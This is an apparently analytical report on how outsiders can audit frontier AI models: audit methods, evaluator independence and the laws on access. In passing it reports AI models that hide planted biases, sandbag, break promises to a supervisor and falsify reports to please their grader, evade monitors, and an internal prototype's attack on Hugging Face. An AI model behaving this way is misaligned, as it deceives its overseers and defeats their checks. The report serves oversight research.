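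White-box tools helped with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With these models, the agent succeeded 40.2% of the time using ordinary chat and 46.9% on average when it also had a white-box tool. With models that had the same weaker training but had learned from conversations, it succeeded about 34% of the time with or without the tools. With models that had the stronger training, white-box tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average compared with chat alone. For the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no black-box or white-box tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

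Individual cases show why prompting worked so well. When a model that favoured Anthropic's researchers had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up on this and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, while none of the white-box tools helped. For a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent's successes rose from one run in 16 to eight with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with another white-box tool, and 15 with each of two black-box tools.

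These results do not show that the public interface is enough, because the agent needed control over how a reply begins or how the software formats the text, and a company that offers only a chat window can withhold both. Outsiders might therefore gain more from a less restrictive way of sending prompts than from the weights, and providing it would be much less risky for the company.

### Why the experiments disagree

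The value of access to a model's internals depends partly on how much outsiders can learn by questioning the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. For example, one model might approve a request only if the risk was low and someone was watching. They trained some models to explain their rule truthfully and some to give a false explanation, and gave the rest no training in explaining it. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

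When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as every white-box tool. When they were false or missing, tools based on gradients improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points, and the other white-box tools gave no reliable help. Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any such tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2).

Here I is the information the tool provides about the model's decisions beyond what the auditor already has, measured in units called nats. If I is 0.02, the best possible auditor gains at most 10 percentage points. If the auditor already has the model's full and truthful explanation of its rule, I is zero and the tool can't help.

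*How to train your model organism* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Black-box audits succeeded more often on models that mentioned their planted bias more often in their written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. An auditor who can read a model's reasoning may therefore not need its activations, unless the model leaves out its real reasons.

Planted flaws may also make white-box tools look better than they are. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma model misdescribed what a short piece of code did in 26 of 30 attempts. The code labelled two numbers "max" and "min" but did not use them that way. When the labels were changed to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error once in 30 attempts. The researchers collected many such cases and asked an AI model to predict which changes to a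 prompt would alter the behaviour. None of three tools for reading activations improved its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier games with planted flaws.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted flaw often leaves an obvious trace, such as a concept that is active inside the model but appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural flaw is usually something in the prompt. The tools tended to pick up both the cause and the behaviour without showing that the cause led to the behaviour. One tool made the connection explicit in only 0.6% of the cases where it existed.

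The study used behaviour that people can explain by changing the prompt, which favours black-box methods. A full investigation of this kind costs only $1 to $2. The Mount Sinai clinicians ran a similar investigation by hand when they tested ChatGPT's crisis banner. The AI in the study could read activations but not alter them, and altering them might have revealed causes that reading them did not. The study also provides little evidence about a model that recognises a test without mentioning it, since there may be no change to the prompt that would show an auditor whether the model has recognised the test.

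The lack of a good model for comparison sometimes limits auditors more than the lack of access to internals. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) looked for signs that someone had tampered with a model's training on one of 141 tasks. Across 108 such models, comparing output probabilities with the original model's worked better than comparing activations. White-box methods ranked every affected task in their top three only when the auditor also had versions fine-tuned on clean data, which outsiders rarely have.

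The auditors' skill also matters. A person on Team 1 recognised an important feature within 90 minutes. The agent in AuditBench got a similar clue about a model that cheated on programming tests, when a sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming problems. But the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and usually missed the cheating. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have surpassed, so current agents may use white-box tools better. They will probably also write better prompts, so it is hard to predict whether better agents will benefit more from access to the weights or from prompting alone.

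### Seeing how training changed a model

An outsider may also want to know whether a company's training methods are making its models less trustworthy. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined whether OpenAI's o3 was learning to please the grader, the automatic program that scored its work. They used four checkpoints from one training run, which taught o3 to solve problems and included no safety training.

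A model optimizing for its grader's approval behaves the same as one optimizing for its developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents that instilled opposite beliefs. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

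| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. So did tests of harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code, although the trend was clearer in some tests than others. Sensitivity to disagreements between users and OpenAI's leadership changed comparatively little. It should also have increased if later checkpoints were simply better at learning from the documents.

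An auditor with only the late checkpoint could have measured the 78-point difference, but without knowing that it was 16 points earlier in the run, she would have had no evidence that this stage of training was responsible for the increase. Højmark and colleagues had to fine-tune and query each checkpoint for this measurement, but they did not need to read activations. People who use the released o3 can't reach any of these checkpoints, so outsiders can fine-tune and query them only if the company allows it.

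### Which problems need which access

Outsiders can often find a flaw without special access if it shows up in ordinary use and depends on something they can change in the prompt. The missing crisis banner and the Khmer request that extracted protected data are both examples. Specialists and permission to run thousands of prompts will usually help more in these cases than access to the weights.

Records are more useful for finding out where a behaviour came from. In Anthropic's game, a team that could at first only query the model succeeded once it could also search the training data. That search was unusually easy because the fictional documents stated the preferences outright. A tendency that builds up from millions of ordinary examples may not appear in any one document, in which case an auditor would do better to compare checkpoints.

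Outsiders have the strongest reason to work on the model itself when it may be concealing something. Fine-tuning has the best evidence, because fine-tuning on one correct example restored the full ability of both sandbagging models, which prompting had not done reliably. The evidence for reading activations is weaker. It sometimes provides a clue that no prompt has produced, but the tools also raise false alarms, and auditors have often failed to use the clues they got. None of this requires a private copy of the weights. An outside auditor who has to choose should ask for fine-tuning, checkpoints and searchable training data before activations.

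## Whether evaluators chosen by the developer can be independent

An outside auditor can ask for fine-tuning access, checkpoints and training data, but the developer decides whether to grant them. The developer usually also chooses the auditor, approves her staff, pays the costs and reads her report before the public does. It can use any of these powers to get a more flattering report without asking her to write anything false.

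### How a developer can influence an honest evaluator

A developer can bias an evaluation by choosing the evaluator, even if all the candidates are honest. Suppose a model gets past its monitors in 30% of attempts, and five honest evaluators would produce estimates that are normally distributed around this figure with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The lowest of the five estimates will on average be 1.16 standard deviations too low, so a company that knows in advance which evaluator will be the most lenient can expect an estimate of about 24%. Real companies can only guess, but an evaluator's earlier reports give them a good idea.

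Payment gives the evaluator a motive to be lenient. Let V be the value of her future work for the company, and q the amount by which a harsh report raises her chance of losing it. Let b be the chance that someone exposes a lenient report as wrong, and L what the exposure would cost her. If she cares only about money, leniency pays when

q × V > b × L.

Suppose an evaluator expects to earn $2.5 million from the developer over five years, and a harsh report makes her 40 percentage points more likely to lose this income. The harsh report then costs her $1 million on average. If being exposed for leniency would cost her $5 million but has only a 5% chance of happening, a lenient report costs her $250,000 on average. Raising the chance of exposure to 20% would make the two costs equal. If somebody else decided who got the next contract, a harsh report would not make her more likely to lose the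 income, and she would have nothing to gain from leniency.

Many evaluators are non-profits whose staff care much more about safety than this calculation assumes. But an evaluator who takes no fee still needs the company to give her access again, and the prospect of that access can influence her in the same way as the prospect of income.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment involving 473 factories, and published the results in 2013. About half the factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other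 engineers repeated a sample of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust). Repeat measurements showed that 59% did, so the auditors had missed or hidden about seven in every eight violations. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories made most of the reduction.

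Gujarat's regulator already certified its auditors, so certification alone had not kept them honest. The new system improved reporting even among auditors who worked under both systems, which suggests that the arrangements mattered more than the auditors' character. But the researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

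The finding about reporting probably carries over to AI better than the finding about pollution. The factories cleaned up because a regulator read the reports and could punish them, whereas an AI company may face only embarrassment. AI evaluations are also harder to check. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but no such limit exists for deception in a language model, and two competent evaluators might honestly disagree. A lenient AI evaluator is therefore less likely to be caught than a lenient pollution auditor. On the other hand, Gujarat's auditors sold a cheap service that their customers needed only for compliance, so they had less to lose by hiding problems than a research group with a reputation for finding them.

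### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give evaluators access similar to an employee's. The leaders of xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators that month.

Anthropic began giving METR this access in October, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR employees moved into the company's offices and that it cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture.

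OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, for the first phase of its programme, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Company and evaluator | Work and access | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risk assessments by six people on site, with employee-like access | METR publishes its results; Anthropic can require some redactions |
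| Anthropic and Accenture | Tests of models, alignment and safeguards | Anthropic pays |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months, looking for models that undermine human control | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
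| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | No fee; no published results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Analysis of model internals to monitor and debug training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Accenture's arrangement most resembles the old system in Gujarat. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Even a small part of Anthropic's share would be a valuable contract. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a report that frightened its customers could cost it sales. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged the problem with payment in the partnership announcement and would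 prefer that a shared fund or a government pay evaluators.

Goodfire has a different conflict of interest. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that might sell itself to the company it evaluates has a strong reason to stay on good terms. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks more like contract work than an assessment. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, because OpenAI's researchers can act on what Goodfire finds, but the public shouldn't treat it as an independent check.

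METR works with both companies, so neither controls all its access. It has also published awkward findings. In November, its report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This is encouraging, although the report was less awkward for Anthropic than it would have been for some developers, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

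### Transluce's six weeks

The most detailed public terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks at OpenAI to examine how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for reward. They can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and read the models' unedited chains of thought. They also see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe.

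Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and desks. OpenAI has to approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company could misuse this power to keep out its sharpest critics, but it needs to vet people who will see its secrets.

Transluce has to ask OpenAI for any further access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which discourages unreasonable refusals. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that is not enough, it can also raise concerns with the committee directly.

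Transluce has editorial control over its report, except that OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information". The second category could cover nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. Transluce can say publicly if the removals made a meaningful difference to its conclusions.

The other, more serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models, although an internal prototype was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found the same tendencies in another such model, the committee would read about them in the unredacted report, but the public would not. A reader who finds nothing alarming in the published version therefore learns little about OpenAI's internal-only models.

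Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It hopes to do a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027. The details are not yet settled, which gives OpenAI some influence over an evaluator it does not pay. There is no sign that OpenAI has used this influence, and Transluce's openness about the terms makes it harder to use.

### Apollo's four months

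Apollo's six evaluators have much more time than Transluce's. They are investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will ask whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether it would be visible in a model's reasoning. For the first stage, OpenAI promised them selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data and records from its monitoring systems.

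Apollo already knows OpenAI's methods well because the two have tested them together, which should save weeks of preparation. But Apollo may also have to judge training methods it studied alongside the people who designed them, and a newcomer might question assumptions that both groups share.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is hard to enforce because the records that show a serious failure will often be confidential too. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how far readers can still assess them. It could report that it found attempts to evade monitoring but removed the transcripts at OpenAI's request. Readers would then know about the problem but would have to trust Apollo about how serious it was.

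Conversations with employees have stricter rules. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the evaluators, the evaluators have to tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

There is a reasonable case for asking the company to confirm such statements, because an employee may be mistaken and a formal statement makes OpenAI answerable for its accuracy. But OpenAI has the least reason to confirm the remarks that matter most. If an engineer mentions that the on-call team routinely ignores a certain alarm, Apollo can use the remark as a lead and look for the ignored alarms in the monitoring records. If its agreed access doesn't cover those records, Apollo may be unable to publish anything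 more specific than that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Critics argue that the programme falls far short of what Altman offered in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. She also objected that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees talk to one another. Mowshowitz noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite evaluators, but he was troubled that it presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

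OpenAI replies that the assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for their questions. It lists checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the responsible researchers. A spokesperson told NPR that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. She added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally.

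The critics are right about the pledge, since Transluce's own description shows that at least one of the four lacks the access Altman promised. But the assessments won't necessarily be poor. METR can learn a great deal about a training run from its checkpoints and transcripts without reading Slack. Slack would be far more useful than checkpoints for finding out whether staff take alarms seriously. OpenAI's restrictions therefore most limit what evaluators can learn about the company's own conduct.

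"Employee-like" is also a loose standard, because an ordinary employee may have no access to unreleased models or security records. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for a more precise standard, the same access as the senior staff who do comparable risk assessments inside the company.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 1 October 2026 (recounted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, Sinkewicz, 2026). Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team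 members* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules on handling information. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack.

In their open letter of 8 October to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers denied mishandling sensitive information or leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

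The three researchers OpenAI dismissed give different accounts of the reasons. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

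Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not disclosed what information it thinks the three mishandled. A company must be able to punish real leaks, or it will stop trusting evaluators and its own staff with secrets. But an employee whose job is to brief an evaluator needs to know in advance what he may share. If colleagues can't tell which of Korbak's conversations broke the rules, they will probably say less to the next evaluator, whether or not the accusation is true.

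The letter also expressed a fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or limiting auditors' access. OpenAI did not end the work; it announced METR as an assessor in November. The restrictions on contact with employees are consistent with the fear about access, but OpenAI might have imposed them even without the dismissals.

### What would make evaluators more independent

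The AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 letter sets minimum conditions for embedded evaluations. Evaluators should have no other significant business with the company, keep full editorial control and accept no reward that depends on their findings. They should be able to talk to the board without the company filtering what they say. The letter also calls for protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and for funding that continues when an evaluator's findings are unflattering.

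By these conditions, Transluce's pilot does well on payment and on contact with the board committee, but worse on publication. The letter would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and critical intellectual property, which is much narrower than "non-public information". A ban on publishing results about internal-only models would also be hard to justify under the letter. Some delay is reasonable when a report describes a flaw that criminals could exploit. In its principles for assessors, OpenAI asks for time to fix findings before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A fixed deadline would stop a company from using a slow repair to postpone an embarrassing report.

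The letter does not ask companies to stop choosing their evaluators, although random assignment was central to the Gujarat experiment. Several signatories work for organisations that hope to carry out these evaluations, and they may also prefer to choose their clients. The letter says its list is incomplete.

If developers paid evaluators through a pooled fund, an evaluator's income would no longer depend directly on her findings. The fund need not be expensive, since thirty full-time evaluators at $500,000 a year each, including equipment, would cost $15 million a year, or $3 million for each of five developers. Its managers would have to be independent of the companies, and the companies would have to commit their money for several years so that they couldn't jointly threaten to stop paying. Government funding would avoid this threat, but it could expose evaluators to political pressure.

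Shared funding does not help much if the company still chooses whom to admit. A third party could assign evaluators, as the researchers did in Gujarat, but frontier AI has only a few qualified groups, and a specialist in biological weapons can't replace a specialist in deceptive models. The third party could keep a list for each kind of risk and let companies reject an evaluator for stated security reasons. Even a limited right of rejection can still bias the estimate. In the earlier example, if the company rejected the two harshest of five evaluators and got one of the other three at random, the estimate would average about 27%, roughly halfway between the 24% it would get by choosing freely and the true 30%.

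Accreditation could establish that an evaluator is competent and has adequate security, which would make it harder for a developer to justify rejecting that evaluator. Gujarat's auditors were certified and still reported falsely, so accreditation would work better if the accrediting body had a second team repeat some of the tests. The developer would have to preserve the checkpoints and tools so that the second team could use the same ones.

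An evaluator who expects to apply to OpenAI next year may soften her report this year. A cooling-off period, which makes her wait before taking a job there, weakens that motive. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include such periods and require evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. A long wait could make it harder to recruit evaluators, because many people with the right skills will want to keep the option of working for a developer. A rule about individual jobs also wouldn't cover a case like Goodfire's, where the company under evaluation considered buying the evaluator. The same waiting period should apply to acquisitions.

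## Whether access should depend on company promises or on law

METR works inside Anthropic and OpenAI because both companies agreed to let it in, and either could withdraw its permission. No American law in force in December 2026 requires a frontier developer to admit an outside evaluator. Illinois has passed a law that will require annual outside audits from 2028, and the European Union can demand access for its own officials or experts. Otherwise, evaluators depend on company promises. Six companies made the most prominent ones at the White House.

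### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four commitments:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack other systems.
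2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord creates no legal duties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding", and nobody announced a way to enforce it. He told reporters that the complexity of models makes it very hard for anyone to come in and examine them. That is an odd reason to rely on the companies, because the third commitment asks outsiders to do much the same thing. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating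 ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed a timetable with the government's AI task force. Stan (2026) gives the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

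| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

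The commitments set no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract on December 31, even if the first audit took years. That deadline also falls a month before the company needs to have any standards for the auditor to check it against. She could use the month to comment on the drafts, but she would then be auditing the company against standards she had helped to write. Each company chooses its own auditor, and none of the four commitments requires it to publish what she finds.

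### The case for leaving access voluntary

Companies can act on a promise much faster than a law can take effect. METR moved into Anthropic's offices the month after Amodei promised to host embedded evaluators. The Illinois legislature passed its audit bill in May 2026, by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), but the requirement to hire an auditor doesn't take effect until January 2028. Developers will probably release several generations of models before then.

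Voluntary terms are also easier to change than legal ones. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research extend their visit when they had more questions about the attack on Hugging Face. If a statute had fixed the length of the visit, they might have had to stop.

The methods may also be too new to write into law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critically reviewed the federal AI framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. The proposal described in detail how federal law would override state law, but it was much vaguer about how to measure risk, where to set thresholds and who would do the assessing. Most of what the system would need does not exist yet. Laws can also become outdated. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House task force report.

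A compulsory audit can turn into box-ticking. Gujarat's compulsory pollution audits missed or hid most violations, even though the auditors were certified. The Illinois audit has a different weakness, which is that a company can make it easier to pass by promising less. The audit checks whether a company complies with its own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains.

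The arguments about flexibility and new methods mostly count against detailed laws. Legislators could require companies to give outsiders access but leave a technical body to update the tests. Box-ticking is harder to prevent, but voluntary audits can suffer from it too. Compulsory audits can also be made more accurate, as a reform in Gujarat showed.

### The case for compulsion

Companies usually keep some discretion in their promises. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's safety framework, which says that external parties will conduct evaluations "as appropriate". Google DeepMind's framework uses the same phrase, and OpenAI's promises outside evaluation "when available and feasible". A company could decide that outside testing of its most worrying model was not appropriate without breaking its promise.

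A company can also make a firm promise and then narrow it, as OpenAI did when it gave evaluators less access than Sam Altman had offered. It presented its programme as fulfilling the accord instead of Altman's offer, a claim that is easier to defend because the accord is worded more loosely.

Voluntary audits may miss the developers that most need them. Suppose that two of ten developers each have a serious hidden flaw and that an audit finds such a flaw 90% of the time. Auditing all ten would uncover 1.8 flaws on average. If only the eight developers without flaws volunteer, the audits find nothing, and the public sees eight clean reports. In practice, companies don't know all their own flaws, so some flawed ones may volunteer. But a company that suspects a problem has more reason to decline than one that doesn't.

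Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers are not among the accord's six signatories, so its deadlines don't apply to them. Their absence is not evidence that they have anything to hide, and Microsoft's chief executive has himself called for embedded evaluators. Unlike the accord, a law can cover a company that would rather not take part. For example, Meta declined to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, but the AI Act still applies to its models in Europe.

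A law would also stop companies from winning customers by skipping tests that their competitors run. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argues that legal liability, regulation and a change in how companies compete are the only way to reduce the risks.

Lawsuits can give outsiders access to a company's records, but only after something has gone wrong. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI in California over the attack on Hugging Face. If the case goes ahead, the court could order OpenAI to hand over documents that no evaluator has seen. Those documents would do little to help anyone test the next model before release.

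### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act is binding, while its Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. In the United States, the relevant laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

| Rule | Does it reach the weights? | Who chooses the auditor? | What is published? | Largest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
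| EU AI Act | Not by name, but the European Commission can demand technical access | The Commission | No duty to publish its evaluations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | It can include work on activations and gradients | The company | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | None of its own | In use since 2025 by companies that signed |
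| Illinois SB 315 | Not by name; auditors get "all materials reasonably necessary" | The company | A summary and a redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Signed; audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 53 | No | No audit required | A safety framework and a report on each new model | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No audit required | A safety framework and reports on models | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect in January 2027 |

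The AI Act gives the strongest right of access. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or if a company's documents are not enough to show that it complies. The office can do the work itself or appoint independent experts. It can ask for access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording is probably broad enough to cover white-box work on the company's servers, though a company might dispute that. The Commission has to give its reasons and a deadline, and it can fine a company that refuses.

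The Code of Practice provides for more regular evaluations. Companies that sign it agree to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test models that pose systemic risks. Companies are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and find nobody suitable. The second exemption could matter a lot while evaluators are scarce. Signatories also choose their own evaluators, so the Code does little to reduce the incentive to pick lenient ones.

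Illinois is the first American state to require an outside audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent in the laws of California or New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Every year, these companies must hire an auditor with access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. A company that dislikes one year's report can still hire a different auditor the next year.

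The act mentions model weights only to protect them. For instance, a company has to describe how it protects unreleased weights from theft. An auditor's access to the weights depends on what is "reasonably necessary" to check the company's compliance. She would have a good case for access if she wanted to repeat a company's test for dangerous abilities, but a weaker one if she wanted to search for flaws that the company's framework doesn't mention. The company can make her work on its premises and forbid her to copy documents or take notes.

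The company has 30 days to publish the report. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why. State officials can ask for the report, but the company may redact that copy too.

The penalties in Illinois are small for companies of this size. A moderately thorough audit might cost $1 million or more, so a company that thought only about money could save by skipping its first audit and paying the fine. Later fines of up to $3 million would make this less attractive. Under the AI Act, a company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined $600 million, 200 times the Illinois maximum. But the bad publicity from a lawsuit by the Illinois attorney general might worry a large company more than the fine.

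SB 315 can also make a company's promises enforceable, because the state can fine a company that does not follow its own published framework. California's law already allows this. If a company wrote in its framework that embedded evaluators would have access to every checkpoint, it could be fined for refusing them. It could still change the framework, but in Illinois it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But companies may put fewer promises in their frameworks if they can be fined for breaking them.

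Another provision lets a company have outside specialists test an unreleased model without first publishing a transparency report. The company must publish that report when it deploys a new model, but lending the model to outsiders mainly for research or evaluation does not count as deployment.

California and New York rely on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved, but they comply even if no outside evaluators were involved. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped after months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence, according to the NYU Stern Center. New York and Illinois require companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI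 Safety Law*).

All three state laws focus on catastrophes. In Illinois, the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that gave bad advice to asthma patients one at a time would fall outside this definition, however many it harmed. The compulsory audit would therefore do little for the doctors and other specialists whose knowledge developers are most likely to lack.

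### Access for government institutes

Governments can test models for things that private evaluators can't easily judge. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* points out that the US government has classified intelligence, secure computers, and experts in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence. Evaluators need to know how a nuclear weapon works to tell whether a model's advice on building one is correct, and few people outside government are allowed to know the details.

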